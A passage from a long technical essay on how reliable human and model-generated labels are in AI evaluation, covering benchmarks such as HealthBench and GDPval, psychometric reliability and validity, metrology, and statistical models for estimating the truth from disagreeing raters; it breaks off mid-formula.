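In OpenAI's HealthBench, physicians write the criteria for a good answer and GPT-4.1 grades answers against them. Physicians' own grades are then used to check GPT-4.1's grading. The benchmark has 5,000 medical scenarios and about 48,000 criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

The file of physician grades for checking GPT-4.1 covers only 34 criteria, each shared by many conversations. Most criteria are specific to one conversation. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which applies HealthBench's criteria to Google's AI-written search summaries, 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria (85 percent) were of this kind. The check therefore supports using GPT-4.1 on these criteria only if the model grades them about as well as the shared ones.

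OpenAI reports the grader's agreement with physicians as a macro-F1 of 0.709. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for the label "met" and the F1 for "not met". The F1 for "met" is the harmonic mean of the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that the physicians also gave and the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the grader also gave. The choice of measure matters because physicians gave the verdict "met" 77 percent of the time. A grader that always answered "met" would agree with 77 percent of their verdicts, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.44, because its F1 would be 0.87 for "met" and zero for "not met". *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the check on a sample of 3,000 responses and obtained 0.707. OpenAI's result is therefore easy to reproduce, but the check still relies on the physicians' grades being correct.

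Unlike Anthropic with TASTE, OpenAI kept the disputed grades, and its researchers described disagreement as inherent in the exercise. Some of the disagreement may be avoidable. Borgohain and Mariathas studied it using tags that a separate group of physicians had agreed on for each prompt. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high for prompts that lacked context or were ambiguously worded as for prompts without uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Adding context and clarifying the wording might therefore yield better reference labels without removing any hard medical questions, though missing information explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

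In April 2026 OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, with 525 cases built around clinicians' own questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.4 outperforms doctors on it, even when the doctors have unlimited time and web access. This result is possible because the reference is a list of criteria, not whatever a competent doctor would write. A doctor who omits a point she considers unimportant loses credit if it is on the list.

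Scoring rules also help define quality. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that HealthBench Professional adjusts its score for length, which can influence automated grading. This adjustment requires a decision about how much to penalize longer answers. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria per case, an answer earns nothing until it meets at least ten of them. Answers that meet four and nine criteria would both get zero, although adding up points would usually favour the one that meets nine.

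OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) bases its main result on expert comparisons rather than a list of criteria. Specialists from 44 occupations compared pieces of work, such as reports and slide decks, without being told which came from a model and which from a human professional. The participating experts had at least four years' experience and 14 on average, and a single comparison took more than an hour. Each model produced three versions for each of 220 tasks, and three graders assessed each version. The specialists agreed with one another 71 percent of the time, and an experimental automated grader agreed with them 66 percent of the time.

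GDPval uses the preferences of experienced professionals as its reference, including their preferences about appearance. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy, so which model ranks higher depends on how much weight graders give to appearance and accuracy. Patwardhan and colleagues also acknowledge that graders may have recognised some models by their style. Grok, for instance, occasionally referred to itself by name.

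The firm Artificial Analysis has since built a follow-up that runs the same 220 tasks and, according to *GDPval-AA v2*, grades the results automatically. This makes frequent comparisons practical, but it replaces the specialists' preferences with a model's grades. Patwardhan and colleagues did not consider their own automated grader a full substitute for experts.

### Reward models as judges of human labels

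In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) checked human labels against reward models, the reverse of the usual practice. For each pair of answers in Anthropic's HH dataset, whose labels cover helpfulness and harmlessness, they counted how many of eight "gold" reward models scored the answer the human chose above the one the human rejected.

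| Reward models that agree with the human label | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|
| None | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 37.1% |

The first two rows add up to the study's main finding, that over 25 percent of the data shows low or no agreement with the committee. Reading this as a rate of human error assumes that the committee is right. In a simulation, a researcher can define a reward model as the truth because it generates the labels. Real labels came from people, so treating the committee as correct requires a different justification.

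Yeh and colleagues chose these models because they scored high on RewardBench, a test of reward models, and had learned from large preference datasets that the researchers consider high-quality. They also reasoned that models trained on other data are less likely to copy errors from the HH dataset, and that a committee should cancel out its members' biases.

High test scores and good training data are reasons to trust the models over HH only if the preference labels used to test and train them are shown to be better than HH's. The use of training data other than HH is a stronger reason, because a model trained on HH would tend to accept HH's mistakes as correct. If each of the eight committee members were right 80 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all eight would reject a correct label about three times in a million. But if they had all learned to favor long answers,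 their unanimous vote might be little more reliable than a single member's vote.

The best evidence for the committee comes from a test in which three new annotators labelled 160 pairs, 40 from each row of the table, and could also answer that both responses were good or both bad. The more reward models agreed with an original label, the more likely the annotators were to agree with it. When both the whole committee and most of the annotators rejected the original label, Yeh and colleagues attributed 64 percent of the pairs to plain mislabelling. In one mislabelled pair, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen answer suggests asking the dog, and the rejected one suggests a bed and toys. Among pairs on which the annotators disagreed with each other, mislabelling accounted for only the 2 percent mentioned earlier. Unanimous rejection by the committee therefore seems to be a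 much better sign of a mistake than disagreement between people.

This supports using the committee to choose which labels people should recheck, but not counting a quarter of the labels as wrong. A committee member has to score one answer above the other, even when both are harmful. Annotators often answered "both are bad" for harmlessness pairs with mixed votes, and a split committee isn't evidence against the human label on such pairs. Yeh and colleagues also used the committee's votes to clean the dataset, and a model trained on the cleaned data beat or tied with one trained on the original data in up to 77 percent of comparisons. But GPT-4 judged those comparisons, and people might not agree with its judgments.

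### What the developers leave open

The agreement figures in these projects look similar, but they can't serve as a ranking of label quality. The raters chose between different numbers of options, and TASTE's figure comes after most of the close cases have gone. The projects also leave different questions about the target unanswered:

| Project | Source of the reference label | Agreement between people | Open question |
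|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Hired labellers | 73% and 77% in two groups | Does helpfulness or truthfulness decide when they conflict? |
| TASTE | One confident researcher per pair | 77% on the pairs kept | Whose judgement counts when researchers differ? |
| HealthBench | Physicians' criteria, which a model applies | 55–75%, depending on the theme | Do answers that meet more criteria lead to better care? |
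| GDPval | Specialists in the occupation | 71% | How much should appearance count against accuracy? |
| Audit of HH | Eight reward models | Fair to moderate among three annotators | Whose preferences did the models learn? |

InstructGPT's developers answered their question differently for training and for evaluation. For HealthBench, even the intended users are partly unclear. *ClinConsensus* notes that OpenAI does not report how the conversations divide between professionals and lay people, who might well need different answers to the same question. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, propose that if end users need to agree with a model's decisions, developers should train and test it on data that represent those users' preferences. This rule would suit a tool that filters comments for a particular community, but it would suit medical advice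 less well because patients may prefer an answer that harms them.

Poor documentation is common well beyond these projects. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) checked 635 benchmarks against a list of things developers should report, including what a benchmark is meant to measure. They found 10.7 percent of the items for the median benchmark. This figure is only a rough guide to how often developers fail to state a target, because the list also covers many technical details and the software that extracted much of the information may have missed some.

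TASTE doesn't define whose judgement its gold labels should match, and this affects individual labels. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 gold labels and three supplied 79. For 16 pairs, most of the comparisons with the other researchers' scores contradict the gold label. All 16 labels may be correct if the target is the considered judgement of the researcher who gave the label, but many are probably wrong if it is the majority view of experienced researchers. In that case, a model loses points on the wrongly labelled pairs for agreeing with the majority. The rubric is unclear about which target was meant, because it calls for researchers' own rankings but also for preferences that an experienced colleague would agree with.

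## What do true value and error mean in measurement theory?

Psychologists long ago had to choose what to count as the true value in exams and personality questionnaires, because nobody can look up how able or anxious a person is. Classical test theory, their standard approach, defines the true value in terms of repeated measurements. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, apply the theory to tests of AI systems, and it also applies to human labels with little change.

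### True scores

Suppose raters score answers from 0 to 100. Classical test theory splits the score Y_ij that rater i gives to answer j into two parts:

Y_ij = T_j + E_ij

T_j is the answer's true score, meaning its average over endless repetitions of the labelling. E_ij, the error, is whatever remains.

The same definition works for yes/no labels if "safe" counts as 1 and "not safe" as 0. If 60 percent of a population would call the short headache answer safe, its true score is the population mean, 0.6. No rater can give 0.6 as a label, so every label contains an error, of 0.4 for "safe" and −0.6 for "not safe". The true score doesn't establish whether the person needed urgent treatment.

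That holds if a new rater supplies each repetition. If the same rater labels the answer repeatedly, the true score becomes the long-run average of her labels. A firm preference for short answers is then part of the true score instead of the error. The theory works with either kind of repetition, so the developer has to choose one.

Truong and Koyejo list three axioms: errors average zero, don't correlate with the true scores, and don't correlate with one another. The first two follow from the definition, because anything that doesn't average out is already in T_j. The third is an additional assumption, which can fail if, for example, two raters discuss an answer before scoring it.

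### How many raters are enough?

Since errors and true scores are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the observed scores. Reliability, r, is the share that comes from the true scores:

r = Var(T) / Var(Y) = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

Nobody observes T, but scores from two raters are enough to estimate r. Their scores for an answer share only T, so the covariance between the two sets of scores equals Var(T). If both raters' scores have the same variance, Var(Y), dividing the covariance by Var(Y) gives the correlation between the raters, so that correlation equals r. For example, if the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points (a variance of 100) and two raters correlate at 0.4, then 40 units of the variance come from true scores and 60 from error.

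Averaging the scores of K raters leaves Var(T) as it was and divides Var(E) by K. The reliability of the average is therefore Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)/K). Writing both variances as shares of the total, r and 1 − r, and multiplying top and bottom by K gives the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910:

r_K = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

With r = 0.4, reliability is 2 / 2.6 = 0.77 for five raters and 4 / 4.6 = 0.87 for ten. The typical error in an answer's score falls from 7.7 points with one rater to 2.4 with ten. Reliability rises more slowly after that, reaching 0.90 with 14 raters and 0.95 with 29.

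Filtering the items raises reliability, much as it raised agreement on TASTE. If dropping the middling answers doubles the variance of the true scores from 40 to 80, the reliability of a single score rises from 0.40 to 0.57 (80/140).

The formula assumes that each additional score comes from a new rater. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in 1972, covers other designs by splitting the error into its sources. Suppose 30 of the 60 units of error variance come from raters' firm views on particular answers and the other 30 from their inconsistency over time. Ten scores from ten raters reduce both parts, which gives the earlier reliability of 0.87. Ten scores from one rater reduce only the inconsistency, so the reliability is 40 / (40 + 30 + 3), or 0.55. But if the developer wants to measure that rater's own view, her firm views count as true variance, and a single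 score has a reliability of 0.70. Truong and Koyejo recommend a small study to estimate these components before a developer pays for more labels, because more raters reduce some kinds of error and more items reduce others.

### Why reliable labels can still be wrong

Errors that all raters share are part of the true score, because they recur each time the rating is repeated. For example, only 20 of the 40 units of true variance might come from the medical soundness of the answers, and the other 20 from the raters' shared preference for kind wording, which is unrelated to soundness.

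| Number of raters | Reliability of the average score | Share of its variance due to medical soundness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Half of the variance in the final scores will reflect kind wording, no matter how many raters the developer hires. The developer cannot detect this from the scores, because two raters correlate at 0.4 whether they share medical judgment or a preference for kind wording.

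Repetition can remove a bias only if it changes whatever causes the bias. If a judge model's verdict depends on the order of the answers, asking again in the same order mostly repeats the error. Truong and Koyejo suggest presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts, which cancels the bias. Adding a rater from the same pool doesn't remove a bias caused by a taste that the whole pool shares.

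Validity is therefore a separate question from reliability. Reliability limits validity, because labels that are mostly noise can't track anything closely. In classical test theory, a score's correlation with any outside quantity can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability, which is about 0.63 when the reliability is 0.4. But a reliability near 1 doesn't show which quantity the labels track.

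Psychometricians disagree about what validity is. Truong and Koyejo follow Denny Borsboom, who holds that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. An older tradition, which they associate with Cronbach and Samuel Messick, treats validity as a matter of degree, increasing with the evidence for an interpretation of the scores. The difference could matter for a label like "helpful", because if helpfulness is several things that raters weigh differently, Borsboom's definition arguably rules out a valid measure of it, while the older view would let a developer defend the label for a particular use.

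Both views require evidence from outside the ratings. For the headache answers, a developer could check whether the rating questions cover everything that matters, including the need for an emergency visit, and whether the scores predict what doctors later find. An editor could also make an answer kinder without changing its advice and see whether its score goes up, which would mean the raters are partly scoring tone.

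Similar arguments are now common in AI research. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) argues that many failures of fairness and validity come from a mismatch between a concept, such as toxicity or merit, and the proxy that represents it in the data. Wallach and colleagues (2025) extended the point to generative AI. They treat evaluation as a social science measurement problem, in which developers have to define the concept, turn it into something they can record, and validate the result. Asking raters "which answer is better?" leaves "better" undefined, so a validation study would have nothing definite to test.

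### Splitting the error into parts

Chew and colleagues apply this way of thinking to the labels themselves. They write the label that rater i gives to item j on trial t, i.e. on one occasion, as

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

μ_j is the item's true label. β_j is the difficulty of the item, which affects every rater. For example, "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" leaves it unclear whether the bird or the cage can talk. ρ_i is the rater's stable tendency. In one of their illustrations, a rater with medical knowledge always labels a claim about vitamin D correctly, and a rater without it always gets the claim wrong. σ_ijt is passing noise, as when someone who knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth marks the claim false on a bad day.

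Labels such as "true" and "false" can't be sums, so Chew and colleagues treat the sum as a propensity to label correctly and convert it into a probability, much as the Bradley-Terry model does with the difference between two scores. Each term in the sum then multiplies the odds of an error.

We can't separate μ_j from β_j using the ratings alone, because both belong to the item and are the same for every rater. The Dawid-Skene model estimates the true labels together with each rater's accuracy, but Chew and colleagues treat a consensus label as the truth. Their "item difficulty" is therefore the tendency of raters to depart from the consensus, and a mistake that every rater makes doesn't count as an error.

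To allow for human label variation, they give each rater her own true label:

μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij

δ_ij is the rater's stable interpretation of the item. One rater may always find "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never, and both may stand by their labels on review. This differs from the rater tendency ρ_i, which concerns how well she applies her own standard. A rater who considers sarcasm offensive but regularly fails to notice it would reject some of her own labels if someone pointed out the sarcasm.

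Chew and colleagues also propose a diagnostic for choosing between a shared truth and individual truths. Raters review one another's labels and say whether each is valid. The model for these reviews is

log-odds(reviewer k accepts rater i's label on item j) = α + rater_i + reviewer_k + item_j + pair_ik

The pair term measures whether some reviewers accept certain raters' labels unusually often. If the item term varies far more than the others, the main problem is that some items confuse everyone, which is consistent with a shared truth. If the rater and pair terms vary far more than the item term, people seem to have different but stable interpretations.

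### A test on language inference

Chew and colleagues tried the model on VariErr, a dataset by Leon Weber-Genzel and colleagues (2024). Each of its 500 items is a pair of statements. Four annotators decided whether the second statement follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and explained their choice. Two months later, the same four people reviewed all the labels and explanations without knowing who had written them, a step few datasets include.

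For the shared truth, the consensus is the label with the most approvals in the review, and any other label is an error. For the individual truth, a label is an error if the annotator later rejected her own explanation for it.

| | Shared truth | Individual truth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation between items | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation between raters | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| Standard deviation between trials | 0.22 | Not estimated |
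| Odds of an error on ambiguous items, relative to other items | 9.05 times | 0.68 times |

The standard deviations are on the log-odds scale. Under the shared truth, a typical label has an 18 percent chance of being an error. That chance rises to 32 percent for an item one standard deviation harder than average, but only to 23 percent for a rater one standard deviation more error-prone than average. A logistic model of this kind has a built-in residual variance of about 3.29, so items account for roughly 14 percent of the total variance and raters for 2 percent. The rest has no identified source.

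The two "trials" are two rules for coding the same label, and the 0.22 measures the difference between them. The first rule marks a label correct if it matches the consensus. The second reverses that result whenever the annotator rejected her own explanation, so a label that differs from the consensus counts as correct if she later rejected her reason for it. The figure doesn't measure passing noise because nobody labelled anything twice, and estimating that noise would require new labels.

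Under the individual truth, differences between items almost vanish and differences between raters become large. A typical rater rejects about 7 percent of her own explanations, while a rater one standard deviation below the average rejects 2 percent and one a standard deviation above it rejects 21 percent. Chew and colleagues take this as a sign that disagreement mainly reflects stable differences between raters. But the two columns count different events. Some people may just be more critical of their own writing two months later, which would produce large differences between raters even if everyone agreed on the correct labels.

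The estimated chance of an error is about 35 percent on ambiguous items and 6 percent on the rest, whereas properties of the text, such as sentence length and shared words, explain almost nothing. But Chew and colleagues call an item ambiguous if the annotators accepted more than one label as valid. An annotator who departs from the consensus and later stands by her label makes the item ambiguous by definition, so ambiguity and error are bound to go together. The same definition helps to explain the 0.68, because that annotator has made no error by her own standard. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the variable comes from the annotations and describe it as a diagnostic, not a cause. These results don't show that ambiguity could predict errors before anyone has labelled the item.

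### What the diagnostic found

In the review, a typical label had about a 90 percent chance of approval. The variance was 1.16 between reviewers, 0.94 between items, 0.23 between pairs and 0.02 between the raters who wrote the labels. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe VariErr better than a shared truth.

The data don't clearly support individual truths by Chew and colleagues' own criterion. If truths were individual, the variances for raters and pairs should be much larger than the variance for items, but both are much smaller. A shared truth doesn't fit either, because items should then vary far more than everything else, but reviewers vary slightly more than items. The conclusion rests mostly on the variance for reviewers, which Chew and colleagues also mention as a possible sign of personal stances. But reviewers can differ because some demand better explanations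 than others, even when they agree on the label.

The pair variance is more relevant because it could show that certain people share an interpretation. Four raters make 16 pairs, including four in which a person reviews her own work. If people rate their own explanations more favorably, that alone would create some pair variance. Chew and colleagues name other possible causes, including a shared shortcut, the same training examples, and a split between experts and novices. They describe the diagnostic as evidence for human label variation, not proof.

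Four people are also too few to estimate how much raters vary. Even if we knew each reviewer's strictness exactly, four values with a standard deviation of 1.08 (the square root of 1.16) could come from a population with a standard deviation anywhere from about 0.6 to 4.0, assuming a normal distribution. The standard deviation for items, 0.97, is well inside that range. By the same calculation, the 0.30 for raters under the shared truth could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1, so even there we can't be certain that raters matter less than items. The estimates for items are more precise because there are 500 of them.

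The model is still useful for planning data collection. A developer who suspects that unclear items cause most of the disagreement would rewrite the instructions, while one who suspects that individual truths cause it would keep every rater's label. To find out which is right, Chew and colleagues recommend using more raters, having them label the same items, and collecting repeated labels over time. Any dataset with several raters per item allows a simpler version of the model that separates items from raters.

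### What metrology would require

Metrology, the science of measurement, follows stricter practices than most labelling projects. A laboratory compares its scales with a reference weight before relying on them. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains, calibration relates an instrument's output to a reference standard. Traceability means an unbroken chain of calibrations connects a measurement to a recognised standard, with a stated uncertainty at each stage.

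For human labels, this would require a set of items with reference values from a better method, regular checks of raters against them, and an uncertainty for every label. Suppose crowd workers match a panel of physicians on 90 percent of yes/no items, and the panel matches later diagnoses on 85 percent. If the errors are independent, the crowd workers match the diagnoses on 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78 percent of items, where the second term counts the items on which two errors cancel out. A developer who reports only the 90 percent omits the panel's disagreement with the diagnoses.

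Existing chains tend to be short. For example, the chain for OpenAI's early summary labels ended with the company's own researchers. A chain for medical facts can be extended to a later diagnosis, but one for tone or helpfulness has to end in somebody's judgement or a convention.

*Metrology for AI*, by the Google researchers Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019), is an early proposal to treat human-labelled benchmarks as instruments. They point out that metrologists regard the true value as unknowable, and they reject the common practice of computing accuracy against a majority or mean as if it were the truth. They recommend reporting how much results vary under the same conditions (repeatability) and under changed ones (reproducibility). Metrology as they describe it has no concept of validity, so they borrow that concept from psychometrics.

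Welty and colleagues use the example of WordSim-353, a benchmark in which at least 13 people rated the similarity of each of 353 word pairs from 0 to 10. The raters' agreement was 0.59, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa. They call the benchmark a low-precision instrument because the ratings of a single pair had a standard deviation of 1.7 points on average. But the benchmark uses the mean of each pair's ratings. If 0.59 is roughly the reliability of one rating, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.95 for the mean of 13 ratings.

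When Welty and colleagues repeated the ratings with 50 new people, the rank correlation between the old and new means was 0.87. The two statistics aren't strictly comparable, but the lower correlation suggests that chance variation between raters doesn't explain all of the change. The mean for "Arafat" and "peace" fell from 6.73 to 1.19. Welty and colleagues attribute many of the largest changes to the passage of time, which affected pairs with famous names most. High reliability at the time of labelling doesn't prevent such changes, so reference labels also need a date.

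Stating an uncertainty is harder for categories than for weights. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) note in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* that metrology's official vocabulary and its guide to uncertainty were developed for quantities and don't define uncertainty for unordered categories. They propose giving each category a probability, which later calculations can use. For the headache answer, this might be 60 percent "safe" and 40 percent "not safe". A developer would have to say whether these numbers represent doubt about a single fact or the shares of a population that hold each opinion, because the same numbers could represent either.

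They also draw on an older distinction between types of scale. The step from cancer stage I to stage II is not the same size as the step from III to IV, so the stages have an order but no meaningful average. Ratings from 1 to 5 may have the same problem. A developer who averages them, as in the Spearman-Brown calculation, assumes the steps are equal.

Others propose using metrology more broadly in AI evaluation. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) treats the evaluation of medical AI as calibration against reference cases, with periodic recalibration and checks for drift. These checks would reveal changes in a system over time, but if physicians mislabelled the reference cases, calibrating against them would reproduce those mistakes. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) outlines a general theory that combines metrology and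 psychometrics with the mathematics of measurement.

The UK government is funding some of this work through a £10.5 million contract, before tax, with the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's metrology institute, for a Centre for AI Measurement, according to a notice on its procurement site, Find a Tender (2026). NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* lists three areas of work: the science of measuring AI, support for companies that test AI systems, and coordination between the groups involved. None is specifically about human labels, although the first could include them.

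## Can the truth be estimated from raters who disagree, without an answer key?

A chain of calibrations must end in a reference value, which many labels don't have. The Dawid-Skene model, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed in 1979, estimates the truth from the raters' labels alone. This can work when raters make different mistakes on different items, because good raters then agree with the others more often than poor ones do.

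### A hidden class and a table of errors

In the Dawid-Skene model, every item belongs to a hidden class, such as "safe" or "not safe". Each rater has an error table, which gives the probability of each label she might assign to an item of each class. If we knew the tables, Bayes' rule would give the probability that an item is safe:

P(safe | labels) = d × L_safe / (d × L_safe + (1 − d) × L_not)

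Here d is the share of all items that are safe. L_safe is the product of each rater's probability of giving the label she gave if the item is safe, and L_not is the same product if the item is not safe. If we knew the classes instead, we could fill in the error tables by counting. Since we know neither, the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts with a guess at the classes and alternates between the two calculations.

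Suppose three raters judge five answers:

| Answer | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Majority | P(safe), round 1 | P(safe), round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | Not safe | Safe | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Safe | Not safe | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Not safe | Not safe | Not safe | Not safe | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Not safe | Not safe | Not safe | Not safe | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Safe | Not safe | Not safe | Not safe | 0.33 | 0.53 |

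The first round takes the majority vote as the truth, which makes two of the five answers safe. A labelled both of them correctly but also labelled one of the three unsafe answers safe. B and C each labelled only one of the two safe answers correctly, and neither labelled an unsafe answer safe. For answer 5, the "safe" term is 2/5 × 1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/10 and the "not safe" term is 3/5 × 1/3 × 1 × 1 = 1/5. Dividing the "safe" term by the sum of the two gives a probability of 1/3 that the answer is safe.

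In the second round, answer 5 counts as one-third of a safe answer and two-thirds of an unsafe one. The share of safe answers rises to 7/15, and A's rate of calling unsafe answers safe falls to 1/4. B and C now each call safe answers unsafe 4/7 of the time. The two terms become 7/15 × 1 × 4/7 × 4/7 = 16/105 and 8/15 × 1/4 × 1 × 1 = 14/105, so the probability that answer 5 is safe is 16/30, or 0.53. The estimate now agrees with A over B and C, and further rounds move the probability towards 1.

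This is because B and C are so reluctant to say "safe" that their "not safe" is weak evidence. But A may have missed a danger in answer 5. The 15 labels are only about 1.6 times as probable under the algorithm's final error tables as under the tables from the majority vote, so the result is unreliable with so little data. EM can also stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so the starting guess matters.

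With more data, Dawid-Skene often beats majority vote. Ibrahim and colleagues report that, on three datasets labelled by paid online workers, majority vote was wrong on 34.9, 21.3 and 10.3 percent of items, and Dawid-Skene on 30.0, 12.0 and 7.3 percent. Some other methods did much worse than majority vote, including one that was wrong on 49 percent of items in the last dataset, so a more elaborate model does not always produce better labels.

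### Difficult items and pairwise preferences

Dawid and Skene's error tables are the same for every item, although some items are obviously harder than others. GLAD, which Jacob Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, gives each rater an ability α and each item an easiness β:

P(rater i labels item j correctly) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_i × β_j))

A rater with an ability of 2 is right 95 percent of the time on an item with an easiness of 1.5, but only 60 percent when the easiness is 0.2. As an item gets harder, her accuracy falls towards 50 percent but never below it. GLAD therefore can't adequately represent an item that misleads most competent raters, like the breast mass that most radiologists failed to report. It would probably treat the majority's label as correct.

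For preference labels, the hidden quantity is a score for each output, and the rater's reliability goes inside the Bradley-Terry formula. In Crowd-BT, from 2013, each rater reports the preference that the formula gives with probability η and the opposite preference otherwise. Newer models for judge models usually multiply the gap between the scores by a reliability γ instead:

P(judge k prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ_k × (r_A − r_B)))

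With the gap of 0.69 from the headache example, a judge picks A 52 percent of the time if γ = 0.1, 67 percent if γ = 1, and 89 percent if γ = 3. The two models differ most when one answer is clearly better. A Crowd-BT rater with η = 0.8 gets a fifth of those comparisons wrong, while a judge with any positive γ gets nearly all of them right once the gap is large enough. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, argue that the γ model suits language models better because they rarely give deliberately false answers but differ in how well they detect small differences.

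Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, fit a similar model to the probabilities that judge models assign to each preference, not just to their choices. They report that it ranks texts better than simple averaging. Judges with higher estimated reliability also tend to contradict themselves less often by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But this consistency doesn't show that a judge is accurate, because a judge that always preferred the longer answer would be consistent too.

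### Why three raters can be enough

Suppose each rater has a single accuracy p for yes/no labels, whatever the true class. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, this gives

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p_A − 1) × (2p_B − 1)

Two raters give one equation with two unknowns, which we can't solve. Three raters give three equations with three unknowns. For example, if A and B agree on 74 percent of items, A and C on 66 percent, and B and C on 62 percent, the left-hand sides (twice each agreement rate, minus 1) are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then (2p_A − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 2p_A − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8, and A is right either 90 or 10 percent of the time. By the same method, B is right 80 or 20 percent of the time and C 70 or 30 percent. Earth scientists use a similar three-way comparison, called triple collocation, for continuous measurements.

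The calculation requires three conditions for its answer to be identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would leave only one solution. First, at least three raters must have many items in common. Second, their errors must be independent given the truth, so that one rater's mistake on an item makes another's no more likely. Third, the developer must assume that raters do better than chance, because accuracies of 90, 80 and 70 percent produce exactly the same agreement as 10, 20 and 30 percent. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the full Dawid-Skene model with several classes has similar requirements. Three raters suffice if their labels carry enough information about every class, but we can't tell from the data which hidden class is which unless we assume, for instance, that each rater's most likely label is the correct one.

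A rater who does worse than chance can still be useful in principle. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) points out that a rater who is right 30 percent of the time carries as much information as one who is right 70 percent of the time, because the developer can reverse the first rater's verdicts. But the developer has to know that the rater is usually wrong, and Li's method estimates this from items with known answers.

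### When raters copy each other

Independence is the hardest of these conditions to satisfy. Suppose A is right 90 percent of the time and B and C are each right 70 percent of the time, but C sometimes copies B. A developer who assumes independence would get the following estimates, even with unlimited data:

| | C never copies B | C copies half of B's labels | C copies all of B's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
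| Estimated accuracy of A (true value 90%) | 90% | 71% | 66% |
| Estimated accuracy of B and C (true value 70%) | 70% | 88% | 100% |
| Share of final labels that are correct | 90% | 78% | 70% |

In the last column, B and C agree on every item, and A agrees with each of them on 66 percent. The only solution in which all three raters beat chance has B and C always right and A right 66 percent of the time. B's labels become the estimated truth, and A's labels count as errors wherever they differ, even though A is the better rater. Copying half of the labels is enough to put the raters in the wrong order.

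Human raters may copy one another for money, but judge models can vote alike without copying. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, list shared training data, similar architectures and reused prompts as causes. They prove that adding judges may not fix the problem. In one of their examples, every judge does slightly better than chance, but on items of one class the judges tend to vote together, sometimes all for the wrong label. A method that assumes the judges are independent treats such a vote as overwhelming evidence and keeps making errors however many judges the developer adds. The best possible method makes almost no errors, because it can identify the class from the near-unanimous vote.

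That best method uses the true pattern of dependence, which a developer would have to estimate. With six judges, the most general version of the model has a separate number for each of the 15 pairs of judges in each class. Balasubramanian and colleagues report that their approach beat the classical methods on three real tasks with six judge models. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a simpler remedy, which is to find groups of raters who give similar labels and combine the labels within each group first. On simulated data built to contain such groups, this outperformed methods that ignored them.

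Asking the same judge model again adds little independent information. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models judge whether answers matched a reference answer, ten times per item. If ρ is the correlation between two ratings of the same item, ten ratings are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9ρ) independent ones. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

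Zhang and Martinez then fitted a model that assumed independence and compared its estimates with human labels. Its 95 percent intervals for how often a judge accepts a wrong answer missed the human-based value in all 42 settings. Adding a term for the correlation raised coverage to 90 percent on the balanced part of the benchmark, but identifying that term requires at least five ratings per item instead of three.

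### Two score levels or three

Developers often want only a ranking of language models, not the correct label for each answer. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) find that whether judge models can recover the true ranking without an answer key depends on the number of score levels.

With two levels, say "correct" and "incorrect", the share of a chatbot's answers that a judge accepts is

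accepted = f + (t − f) × π

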